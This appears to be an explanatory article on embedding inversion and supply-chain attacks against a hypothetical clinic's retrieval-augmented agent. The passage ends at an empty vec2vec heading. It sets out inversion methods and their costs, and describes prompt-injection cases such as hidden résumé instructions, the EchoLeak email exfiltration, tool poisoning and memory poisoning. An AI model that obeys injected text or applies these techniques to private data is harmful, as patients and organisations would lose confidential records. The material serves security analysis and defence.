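# Embedding inversion and supply-chain compromise in retrieval-augmented and agentic AI systems

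## What are embeddings and agent supply chains, and where can each be attacked?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Organisations that want a language model to answer questions from their own documents usually store an embedding of every passage, so that software can find relevant passages by meaning as well as by keyword. Embeddings retain much of the original text's content, even though people can't read it from the numbers. Embedding inversion means reconstructing the text, or facts about it, from its embedding.

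An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. Most organisations build agents partly from code, models and written instructions that they download, and connect them to services that other people run. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a component the victim chose to install or connect. In any agent that can search private documents, such an attack can also create a risk of embedding inversion, because the compromised component may be able to reach the stored embeddings.

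Staff at a hypothetical clinic use such an agent to search patient notes, message patients and colleagues, and run short programs, for instance to tabulate blood results. The agent's design is ordinary.

### From a patient note to the prompt

Suppose a doctor writes a two-page note about a patient, Maria Keller, who has had chest pain since Monday. Indexing software splits the note into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, and a neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into one embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, write this model as a function φ that maps a sequence of tokens x (words and pieces of words) to a vector e = φ(x) of d numbers. The value of d is typically between a few hundred and a few thousand, and doesn't depend on the chunk's length.

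The clinic keeps its embeddings in a vector database, which returns the embeddings closest to a query. Many organisations rent one from a hosting company. Morris and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the customer sends the host only embeddings. The host returns the index of the matching document, and the customer's system looks up the text. Other deployments store each chunk's text beside its embedding, which is simpler to build but lets anyone who steals the database read the text without reconstructing it from the embeddings.

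When a nurse asks which patients reported chest pain this week, the embedding model encodes the question too. The database then ranks the chunks, commonly by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that both vectors point the same way. For example, if embeddings had only three numbers, the question might be (2, 1, 2), the chunk from Keller's note (1, 2, 2), and a chunk about parking permits (2, −2, −1). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For the question and the note, the products sum to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For the question and the parking permits, they sum to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the database returns the note instead.

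Software then copies the text of the top-ranked chunks, including the note, into the prompt alongside the clinic's standing instructions and the nurse's question. The language model uses this prompt to write its answer. Fetching relevant chunks and adding them to a language model's prompt before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Inversion uses the same measure in the opposite direction. An attacker who holds an embedding e looks for the text whose own embedding lies closest to it:

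$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Morris and colleagues treat a cosine similarity of exactly 1 between the embeddings of a guessed text and the original as confirmation that the guess is right, because two different texts very rarely share an embedding. Trying every possible text is infeasible, so their method, Vec2Text, generates a guess and then corrects it. In its most favourable test, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

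### What the assistant depends on

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in inputs, keeps state across turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The clinic's assistant does all of this, and it needs outside parts to do it:

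- Packages, which are bundles of reusable code. The developers pick some for reading PDF files or talking to the database, and each of those brings in further packages that its own author picked.
- Model files, which hold the trained parameters of a neural network. The clinic downloads its embedding model in this form.
- MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents find and call tools offered by separate servers. The clinic connects one server for messaging and another for the appointment calendar.
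- Skills, which are installable folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a task such as drafting a referral letter.
- Hosted services, which run on somebody else's machines. Here they are the language model itself and the vector database.

Much of this comes from registries, public services where people download packages, models, tools or skills. npm is a registry for JavaScript packages, Hugging Face for models and ClawHub for skills.

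Ordinary software also has a supply chain, but developers normally settle its contents before release. John Sotiropoulos co-leads the agent security work of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks. In *Agentic Security* (2026), he points out that agents load third-party tools, prompt packs and MCP connections while they run, and trust them without strong verification. A security review of the clinic's assistant in March may therefore not cover what the assistant loads in June.

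### Why text can act like code

A conventional database can store the sentence "send this file to the following address" without acting on it, because the program around it treats the sentence as data and only the program's code determines what the computer does. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It receives the clinic's instructions, the tool descriptions, the retrieved chunks and the nurse's question as one sequence of tokens. According to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, the architecture "can't natively distinguish an administrative command from a raw data payload". Developers can label the parts of a prompt and train models to give some parts priority. This makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction, but it does not enforce a boundary the way a processor or an operating system can.

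Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé as white text on a white background. The hiring system indexes the résumé, later retrieves it, and follows the instruction to recommend the applicant.

An attack on an agent can result in an action instead of a bad recommendation. Sotiropoulos writes that agents "interpret text as intent" and describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails an organisation a message containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it uses the employee's permissions to compile earlier emails and attachments and send them out, without the employee clicking on anything. The clinic's assistant similarly has access to private notes and can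 send messages, and it can also run code.

Attackers can use skills and tool descriptions as well as retrieved documents. A skill consists of instructions by design. The publisher of an MCP server writes the descriptions an agent reads to learn what each tool does, and can hide commands in them (tool poisoning). An attack can also affect the agent after the session ends. Chu describes a document, retrieved during a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated task.

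### Where an attacker can stand

How much an attacker can do to the clinic depends mostly on the position the attacker starts from.

| Attacker | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Thief of a database copy | Every stored embedding and its labels, such as document numbers; the chunk text too, if the clinic kept it there | Nothing, since the copy is a snapshot |
| Curious hosting provider | The same, kept up to date, plus the embedding of every question staff ask | Stored entries and search results, though a merely curious provider leaves them alone |
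| Customer sharing the same database | Its own data; other customers' chunks, or hints about them, where separation fails | Its own documents, which can surface in other customers' searches where separation fails |
| Publisher of a malicious component | For installed code, whatever the assistant's process can read; for a remote MCP server, whatever the agent sends it | Files and memory within the component's reach, and the text that steers the agent |
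| Hijacker of an honest component | Whatever the honest component could already see, at every site that uses it | The next version, which existing users install in good faith |

The thief and the provider have the embeddings and want to recover the text. This is easiest if they can run the clinic's embedding model themselves, which is simple when the model is a public download. If they can't, Morris and colleagues note that an attacker could learn to reverse the model from texts paired with the embeddings it produced for them.

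A customer who shares the database has less to work with but does not need to break in. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's warning that working authentication may not stop this customer from deducing things about what other customers have stored.

Malicious components differ in what they can access. A package runs inside the assistant's process and can read Keller's note as plain text, so a malicious publisher doesn't need inversion. Inversion becomes useful when a component can reach the vector database but not the original notes, as a backup or monitoring tool might. If that tool can also call the clinic's embedding model, an attacker can use it to generate as many known pairs of text and embedding as they need. A malicious skill can steal credentials, modify files or leave hidden instructions in an agent's memory, according to SecureFlag's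 *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). A remote MCP server receives only what the agent sends it, but its descriptions and replies enter the prompt and can instruct the agent to send more.

The hijacker may do exactly what the malicious publisher does, but the clinic needs different defences against each. Checking a publisher's reputation helps against a stranger with a week-old account, but not against an attacker who has taken over the account of a maintainer whom thousands of developers rightly trust.

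### How OWASP classifies the two threats

The clinic needs two separate OWASP lists, one for language-model applications and one for agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the first covers the model as a component inside an application, while the second covers it as an actor with tools, memory and downstream consequences.

OWASP's current list of language-model risks, dated August 3, 2026, places supply chain fourth (LLM04:2026) and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth (LLM09:2026) (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media, the supply chain entry covers software dependencies as well as third-party models, training data, adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) and model files.

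OWASP's vector entry ranked eighth in 2025, and Invicti reports that its scope has not changed since. The 2025 text explicitly lists embedding inversion, alongside unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, and poisoned documents. It recommends access control, source validation, data classification and logging. These measures govern who and what gets into the database, but they don't alter the embeddings, so they don't help once a thief has a copy.

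*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) sets out ten categories for agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Supply-chain compromise falls under ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which covers tools and other components that an attacker can poison while the agent is running. ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, includes the documents a RAG system retrieves, but it concerns what an attacker writes into them. No category is devoted to recovering text from embeddings.

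A third OWASP project, *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* by Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, covers only skills. It lists Malicious Skills (AST01) and Supply Chain Compromise (AST02) separately, though "supply-chain compromise" in its wider and more usual sense includes both.

The rankings are weak evidence of how often these problems occur. According to Invicti, three quarters of the weight in the 2026 language-model list came from a vote among practitioners, and the rest came from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vector entry also combines inversion with several other problems, so its ninth place doesn't show how common inversion is.

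### How researchers score an attack

Inversion studies compare the reconstructed text with the original. Exact match is the share of reconstructed texts that are identical to their originals, though differences in capitalization and punctuation may or may not count, depending on the study. Because a nearly correct reconstruction still counts as a failure, researchers also measure word overlap.

BLEU takes the share of single words in the reconstruction that also occur in the original, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

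$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP penalizes reconstructions that are too short. Suppose the original reads "Keller reports chest pain since Monday" and the attacker recovers "Keller reports chest pain since Sunday". The shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, their product is 1/3, and BLEU is 0.76, or 76 on the usual 100-point scale. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, here five words out of six, for a score of 0.83. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. It is also 0.83 here if each word counts as one token, and it would be the same if the recovered words were in the wrong order.

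None of these scores measures harm directly. The reconstruction above fails on exact match but reveals a named patient's symptom. When Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on clinical notes, it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the patients' full names. A clinic can therefore learn more about potential harm from studies that also count recovered names, diagnoses or other specific facts than from overlap scores alone.

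Defences should also be scored on search quality, since a change that hides the text may also make the search worse. The usual measure is nDCG@10, which rates how well the first ten search results are ranked. Each relevant result at rank i contributes its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1), and the total is then divided by that of a perfect ranking. If Keller's note is the only relevant result, the score is 1 when it ranks first and falls to 0.5 if a defence pushes it down to third.

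## How is text reconstructed from an embedding?

Simple arithmetic shows that an embedding is large enough to hold a short text, but researchers took several years to find a practical way to recover the text.

### How much an embedding can hold

Many of the experiments below attack GTR-base, an open embedding model from Google that turns any text into 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, one embedding takes up

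$$768 \times 32 = 24{,}576 \text{ bits},$$

or about three kilobytes. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a passage of 32 tokens (around 25 words) needs at most

$$32 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 480 \text{ bits}.$$

The embedding therefore has about fifty times the room that the passage needs. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general form of this limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each, and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, can hold at most L tokens:

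$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

For GTR-base and a 32,000-token vocabulary, L is about 1,640 tokens, which is longer than a typical chunk.

This shows only that the text would fit. An embedding model could give every note about chest pain the same 768 numbers. Each embedding would still take up 24,576 bits, but a thief would learn only the topic. Developers train embedding models to give related texts similar embeddings, which doesn't require preserving the exact wording. In The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (2024), Jack Morris, the Vec2Text paper's lead author, writes that a neural network can't add information about its input and that its layers certainly destroy some.

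Even a vector optimized only to store text holds far less than the limit. Kuratov and colleagues froze a language model's parameters and, for one text at a time, adjusted a single input vector until the model could predict at least 99% of the text's tokens. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the formula gives a limit of 1,931 tokens, but the longest text that fitted was 512 tokens. With random words instead of prose, the maximum fell to 316, because unpredictable words take up more of the vector's capacity. For the same reason, ordinary prose needs fewer than the 480 bits calculated above. Search embeddings are produced differently, so these results don't apply to them directly, but they are a good reason not to treat the limit as an estimate of how much text an embedding holds.

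Another possible obstacle is that different texts might have the same embedding. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, argue that no exact inverse can exist, because embedding models commonly pool token vectors into one, and different texts can produce the same result. Morris agrees in The Gradient that frequent collisions would make inversion hopeless, but reports that his team never observed one. The two positions are compatible, because some texts must collide when there are infinitely many texts and only finitely many embeddings, but an attacker only needs the short, plausible ones to have different embeddings.

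### From loose words to whole sentences

There are about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to embed and compare one by one.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried the easier task of recovering a sentence's words without their order. They first considered an attacker who has the embedding model's parameters. This attacker replaces each choice of word with adjustable weights over the whole vocabulary, then uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the resulting embedding moves closer to the target. The method worked moderately well on shallow models, but its F1 score on BERT, a 12-layer language model, was below 1%. The score rose to about 50% after they trained a linear map from BERT's final embedding back to the average of its input word vectors.

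An attacker who could only send texts to the model and receive embeddings did at least as well. Song and Raghunathan embedded 200,000 sentences from books and trained a small network to predict each sentence's words from its embedding. On 100,000 other book sentences, their better version reached F1 scores of 55% to 74%, depending on the embedding model. Scores fell by only two to five points when they trained the network on Wikipedia, so the attacker did not need texts from the same source as the victim's. Recovering word order remained an open problem, for which they suggested language modelling.

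Those scores overstate the danger. When Li and colleagues reran the two word-prediction methods, the output was mostly common words such as "I", "the" and "to", and it contained fewer than 3% of the names and other named entities in the original sentences. Even a perfect set of words can mislead because, as they point out, "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" could mean either that Alice likes Bob or that Bob likes Alice.

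Their own attack, the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), writes a sentence in one pass. It uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and puts the embedding where the vector for the first token would normally go. If the embedding has the wrong number of dimensions, one extra layer resizes it. GPT-2 then learns to predict each word w_i of the original from the embedding and the words before it, by minimising

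$$-\sum_i \log \Pr\left(w_i \mid \phi(x), w_0, \dots, w_{i-1}\right)$$

Li and colleagues tested GEIA on chat messages averaging about 12 words. ROUGE-L ranged from 56 to 65 and BLEU from 16 to 23 across five embedding models. GPT-2 given the first word of each message but no embedding scored only 13 on ROUGE-L, which suggests that most of the recovered content came from the embedding rather than GPT-2's general knowledge of how people chat. GEIA recovered 28% to 56% of named entities in the chat messages, but only 15% to 18% in a dataset based on Wikipedia. When GEIA reconstructed a question about the population of Fresno, most of its outputs were correctly about a city's population in 2010, but seven out of ten named the wrong city or none.

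### Vec2Text: guess, embed, correct

Morris and colleagues assumed the attacker can query the embedding model but can't see inside it. That rules out using the model's gradients, so they trained two networks to search for the text whose embedding is closest to the target.

One network makes a first guess at the text from the target embedding. It starts from T5, a Google language model that takes in one sequence and writes another. Because an embedding is a single vector, a small extra network expands it into a sequence of 16 vectors. Training works much as in GEIA, with millions of texts paired with their embeddings. According to The Gradient, the guess usually has the right topic and some of the right words, but in the wrong order.

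The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target embedding. On 32-token passages, first guesses had an average similarity of 0.91 to the target. A similarity below 1 means the guess is wrong, and the difference between the two embeddings contains information about how to correct it.

**The correction.** The other network, also based on T5, has four inputs:

- the target embedding, e
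- the embedding of the current guess, ê
- the difference between them, e − ê
- the words of the current guess

Each of the three vectors again becomes 16 vectors, so the network processes a sequence of 48 + 32 = 80 vectors for a 32-token guess. It then generates a complete new text, which becomes the next guess.

Morris and colleagues ran the first-guess network on their training texts, embedded its guesses, and trained the correction network to output the original texts. Training therefore covers only one round of correction. The correction network can still improve a text over many rounds, probably because the guesses in its training data ranged from poor to nearly right, and so included texts like those it corrects in later rounds.

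The following table is an invented illustration, including the similarity values. The original sentence is "Maria Keller has had chest pain since Monday."

| Stage | Text | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | Maria Kessler had pains in her chest on Sunday. | 0.90 |
| Round 1 | Maria Keller had chest pain since Sunday. | 0.96 |
| Round 2 | Maria Keller has had chest pain since Sunday. | 0.99 |
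| Round 3 | Maria Keller has had chest pain since Monday. | 1.00 |

A real example from Morris and colleagues follows a similar course. The original text is a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess, with a similarity of 0.85, had the right name but the wrong birth date and birthplace. After two corrections, only a comma was missing, and the third restored it.

**Searching over whole sentences.** A single chain of corrections can get stuck on a text that is almost right. In principle, the attacker should predict the next guess g′ by considering every possible current guess g, with its embedding φ(g), and weighting it by its probability:

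$$\Pr(g' \mid e)=\sum_{g} \Pr(g \mid e)\,\Pr\left(g' \mid e, g, \phi(g)\right)$$

There are far too many guesses to add up, so Vec2Text approximates the sum with beam search. In each round, it starts with b guesses and generates b corrections of each. It then embeds all b² candidates and keeps the b different texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. Language models often use beam search to choose among partly written sentences, but here every candidate is a complete text, so the attacker can embed it and measure how close it is to the target. With b = 8, the widest beam that Morris and colleagues tried, each round involves up to 64 candidates.

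### Results on 32-token passages

Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on Wikipedia passages and tested it on others from the same collection, all cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base. Seputis, Li and colleagues later repeated the test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). The last column shows their results, and the other columns show the original ones.

| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Exact match, Seputis and colleagues |
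|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction (Song and Raghunathan) | 0.3 | 51 | 0% | – |
| GEIA (Li and colleagues) | 1.0 | 47 | 0% | – |
| Vec2Text, first guess only | 31.9 | 67 | 0% | 0% |
| Vec2Text, 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0% | 1% |
| Vec2Text, 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| Vec2Text, 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| Vec2Text, 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 94.0% |

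BLEU is a harsh measure for the two earlier methods. Word prediction isn't designed to recover word order, so a BLEU score near zero was inevitable. Its token F1 of 51 is a fairer summary. GEIA's BLEU score of 1.0 is far below the 16 to 23 that Li and colleagues reported, but they used shorter, simpler texts and different embedding models.

Vec2Text's first guess already scores 31.9, so the correction loop can't explain all of its advantage over GEIA. Vec2Text generates this guess in one pass, as GEIA does, but it starts from a pretrained language model, whereas the main GEIA tests used a GPT-2 trained from scratch. Vec2Text also spreads the embedding over 16 vectors instead of one. The table doesn't show which difference matters more.

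The loop accounts for the rest, and it works only because it embeds each new guess. Morris and colleagues also trained a version that corrects its guesses without embedding them. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 4.2% of passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the version with feedback. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. Vec2Text recovered 50.0% of passages within 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6% when it started from the trained network's guess.

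Without beam search, going from 20 to 50 rounds of correction adds almost nothing. By then the average token F1 is 96 or 97, so most of the failures are probably near misses like the missing comma above. Beam search takes longer but more than doubles the exact match rate, because the attack can drop a candidate that has stopped improving. Seputis and colleagues found that more rounds and wider beams both raised the score, but that an attacker with limited time usually gains more from extra rounds.

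The figures for 20 and 50 corrections without beam search are less certain than the others. For 50 corrections, exact match was 40.6% in the main results of Morris and colleagues, 52.0% in their feedback test and 59.1% in the later reproduction by Seputis and colleagues. Results with beam search varied much less, at 92% and 94%. Seputis and colleagues used the original team's trained networks, so they confirmed that those networks perform as reported, but not that someone else could train equally good ones. The 92% also applies only to GTR-base. For texts of the same length, exact match for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 was 60.9%, and it falls sharply for longer texts.

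### What the attack costs

The attacker needs known pairs, computing time to train the two networks, and further access to the embedding model during the attack.

Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages to attack GTR-base. Anyone can download that model, so producing the pairs takes only computing time. For a commercial model, the team calculated that embedding 5 million texts of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.0001 per thousand tokens. The correction network also needs an embedding of the first guess for each text, which would roughly double the cost to $70 if the guesses are about as long.

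Training costs more. Morris and colleagues needed about two days on four professional graphics cards (GPUs) for their slowest network. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reported training times for three embedding models, using 8.8 million web passages of up to 128 tokens and five GPUs:

| Embedding model | First-guess network | Correction network |
|---|---|---|
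| GTR-base | about 4 hours | about 28 hours |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | about 13 hours | about 48 hours |
| Mistral mistral-embed | about 15 hours | about 46 hours |

The runs took about 773 GPU-hours in total. The first guesses for the OpenAI model alone filled about 192 GB of disk space. Elaasar and Lopes caution that network calls and stored results affected the times, and they don't report what they paid for embeddings.

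An attacker needs to train the two networks only once per embedding model, because they then work on any embedding from that model, whoever made it. Morris and colleagues note that many organisations rely on the same few large models. An attacker who targets the clinic's embedding model may therefore already have trained the networks to attack somebody else.

Inverting one embedding costs little. With 50 rounds and 64 candidates per round, Vec2Text makes at most 3,200 embedding calls per passage, which would cost about one cent for 32 tokens at the 2023 price. Time matters more for a large database. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 25 minutes on one GPU to invert 800 GTR-base embeddings of 60- to 80-character texts, with up to five corrections and no beam search. At that rate, about two seconds each, one GPU would need about three weeks to invert a million embeddings. Longer texts, more corrections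 or beam search would add time, though an attacker could split the work across several GPUs or start with the embeddings most likely to be valuable.

The repeated calls also give the company that runs a commercial embedding model a chance to notice or limit the attack. Newer methods don't need these calls. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a network on 2 million samples to fill in all the words of a text in parallel over eight passes, without embedding its guesses. It recovered 81.3% of tokens in 32-token texts, leaving about six wrong in each. Once trained, the network can run entirely on the attacker's own machine.

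## What can an attacker recover with less access to the embedding model?

Vec2Text requires millions of known pairs and keeps querying the embedding model during the attack. Someone who steals a copy of the clinic's database may have no pairs and no way to query the model. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) later reduced the number of known pairs required to about a thousand. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) require no pairs collected in advance, but both attacks still query the model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts with only a collection of embeddings and no knowledge of which model produced them.

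An attacker with less access recovers less. Vec2Text often returns the exact text of a short passage. The newer attacks usually return the gist, for example that a patient has chest pain, but not the patient's name or the day the pain started. An attacker can also skip reconstruction and compare an embedding with a list of labels, such as diseases. This method, called attribute inference, can reveal a diagnosis without recovering any sentences from the patient's note.

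| What the attacker needs | Attack | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of known pairs, and queries during the attack | Vec2Text, by Morris and colleagues | Exact text of 92% of 32-token passages |
| Millions of known pairs, but no queries afterwards | Diffusion, by Xiao | 75% to 81% of tokens in 32-token texts |
| About 1,000 known pairs | ALGEN, by Chen and colleagues | Gist: ROUGE-L of 41 on OpenAI embeddings, 19 on text from another source |
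| Queries only | ZSInvert, by Zhang and colleagues | Gist: token F1 of 50 to 60 on 32-token passages |
| Queries only | Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues | Gist: ROUGE-L of about 26 on OpenAI embeddings |
| Only stolen embeddings | vec2vec, by Jha and colleagues | Some information about up to 80% of 50 emails; disease labels for some medical records |

The tests used different texts and measures, so the last column gives only a rough ranking. The access levels in the first column aren't strictly ordered either, because an attacker who can query the model without limit can also produce millions of known text-embedding pairs, and would then do better with Vec2Text. The query-only attacks suit an attacker who wants a few texts quickly or doesn't want to train new networks for every embedding model.

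### Known pairs without later queries

The diffusion attack still works if an attacker can query the model for a while and then loses access, perhaps because the provider closes their account. It fills in all the words of a text in parallel and can revise the whole text on each pass, whereas Vec2Text and GEIA write from left to right, so an early mistake can affect every later word in that pass.

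The embedding steers the network by adjusting its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it. Xiao could therefore use the same design for different embedding models, but had to train it separately for each one. The best token accuracy was 81.3%, for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, compared with 78.5% for EmbeddingGemma-300m and 77.3% for jina-embeddings-v3.

### ALGEN: a linear map from a thousand pairs

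ALGEN splits the attack into a large task that doesn't involve the victim's model and a small one that does. The attacker first trains a text generator to turn embeddings from their own model back into text, and can produce as many text-embedding pairs as they like. Chen and colleagues used 150,000 public texts, and training took three hours on one GPU.

The generator can't read the clinic's embeddings, because the two models represent the same text with different numbers. The attacker uses the known pairs to convert between them. Suppose the attacker has b texts with embeddings from the clinic's model. They embed the same texts with their own model and look for the matrix W that best turns each clinic embedding e_V into their own embedding e_A:

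$$\min_{W}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\left\|e_A^{\,i}-e_V^{\,i}W\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the rows of E_V and E_A hold the two sets of embeddings, the solution is

$$W=(E_V^{\top}E_V)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A$$

The attacker then multiplies each stolen embedding by W and passes the result to the generator. The inverse in the formula exists only if the attacker has at least as many independent pairs as the clinic's embeddings have dimensions. With fewer pairs, many matrices fit the pairs exactly, and the pseudoinverse, a standard generalisation of the formula, gives the smallest one.

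With 1,000 pairs, ROUGE-L ranged from 38 to 46 across six embedding models, and two OpenAI models scored 41. Random vectors scored 7. The generator scored 54 when Chen and colleagues gave it embeddings from the attacker's own model, which need no conversion. The generator therefore limits the scores more than the conversion does, and a better one would probably raise them.

Chen and colleagues also overstate their result when they write that a single known pair is enough for a partially successful attack. One pair gave a ROUGE-L of about 10, only three points above random vectors, and thirty pairs gave more than 20.

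The score of 41 also depends on the test texts. On passages from a web search dataset, ALGEN scored 24 against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 when the attacker had prepared with text from the same dataset, and 19 with general web text. Someone attacking the clinic would probably have to prepare without clinical notes, so 19 is the better guide.

Specific facts were harder to recover than general content. Chen and colleagues compared the named entities in the original and reconstructed texts. For OpenAI embeddings, the F1 score was 22% overall, 34% for organisations and 14% for dates.

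Word overlap can also understate what an attacker learns. ALGEN turned a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The two share almost no words, but an English-speaking attacker may find the translation more useful than the original. *LAGO* (2025) builds on ALGEN's alignment, using similarities between languages to improve attacks across them.

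### ZSInvert: a guided search

Zhang and colleagues use an ordinary language model to propose text and the victim's embedding model to check it. Their method, ZSInvert, has three stages:

1. The language model starts from an open-ended request for a story. At each step it suggests 30 likely next tokens for each of 30 unfinished texts. The attacker embeds all 900 candidates and keeps the 30 closest to the target embedding.
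2. The attacker asks the language model for a sentence similar to the best result, and repeats the search from there.
3. A second language model takes the rough reconstructions so far and predicts the original. Its answer becomes the starting point for another round of stages 2 and 3.

ZSInvert's corrector takes only text as input, so an attacker can reuse it for other embedding models, unlike Vec2Text's correction network. Zhang and colleagues trained the corrector in ten minutes on reconstructions of 400 documents, all from the embedding model Contriever. It then raised token F1 by 15 to 27 points on three other models.

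After nine rounds, ZSInvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60 on 32-token passages from web pages. It took about 90 seconds per passage on one GPU. Vec2Text with beam search reached 99 on Wikipedia passages of the same length.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that ZSInvert needs many fewer queries than Vec2Text holds only for a small number of texts. With 900 candidates per token, one search for a 32-token text requires about 28,000 embeddings, and nine rounds require about 250,000. Vec2Text needs 5 to 10 million embeddings for training, but then at most 3,200 per passage. ZSInvert's total would exceed Vec2Text's after 20 to 40 passages.

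Zhang and colleagues also tested ZSInvert on the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose internal mail is public. They asked GPT-4 to compare each original with its reconstruction and judge whether the reconstruction leaked any information. For every embedding model, GPT-4 answered yes for more than 80% of emails. In one example, the original congratulated a colleague on a promotion to "MD", and the garbled reconstruction included the congratulations, the promotion and the title, which would matter if the promotion were secret. However, GPT-4 could also answer yes when the reconstruction revealed only a harmless topic, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many emails leaked confidential information.

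### Zero2Text: learning the map during the attack

Zero2Text also builds a text one token at a time, but it queries the victim's model only for the most promising candidates. To find them, the attacker embeds the candidates with a local model and estimates the embeddings the victim's model would return. The attacker then uses the embeddings from the actual queries to improve the estimates.

The estimates come from a matrix W, as in ALGEN, but here it converts the attacker's embeddings into the victim's. After step t, E_t holds the local embeddings of all the candidates that the attacker has queried so far, and Ẽ_t holds the victim's embeddings of the same candidates. The attacker updates W by ridge regression:

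$$W_t=(E_t^{\top}E_t+\lambda I)^{-1}E_t^{\top}\tilde{E}_t$$

The formula differs from ALGEN's only in its direction and in the term λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This term guarantees that the inverse exists even after a few queries, and it stops W from fitting those few answers too closely.

Zero2Text ranks each candidate by the sum of the language model's score for the next token, which favours fluent text, and the estimated similarity to the target embedding, which is weighted more heavily as W becomes more accurate. The number of queries falls by a fifth with every token. The attacker fits W afresh for each stolen embedding, so W only has to be accurate for texts similar to the one that was embedded, and the attacker doesn't need to know the subject in advance.

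Kim and colleagues tested 200 web passages and 200 biomedical texts. These are the ROUGE-L scores against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large:

| Attack | Web passages | Biomedical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, trained on 1,000 pairs | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| ALGEN, aligned on 1,000 pairs | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| Zero2Text | 26.1 | 24.6 |

The comparison favours Zero2Text. The competing methods had only 1,000 pairs, all from a different domain. Vec2Text's scores show only that it fails without enough data. A thousand pairs is a fair number for ALGEN, but it used the same pairs for every text in the test, whereas Zero2Text made an average of 2,180 queries per text. ALGEN improved with up to 5,000 pairs, though the gains became smaller.

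A reconstruction can also mix recovered facts with the language model's inventions, and an attacker has no easy way to tell them apart. For example, one original text described BACnet, a communication protocol used mainly in building automation, heating and ventilation. Zero2Text recovered the name and the purpose but added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the building industry, which the original didn't say.

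The queries for one text came to about 14,000 tokens, which would cost roughly $0.0014 at OpenAI's 2023 price. Attacking a million stolen embeddings would cost about $1,400 but require submitting about 2.2 billion candidate texts. Zero2Text is therefore better suited to a few valuable embeddings than to a whole database.

### vec2vec: translation without pairs

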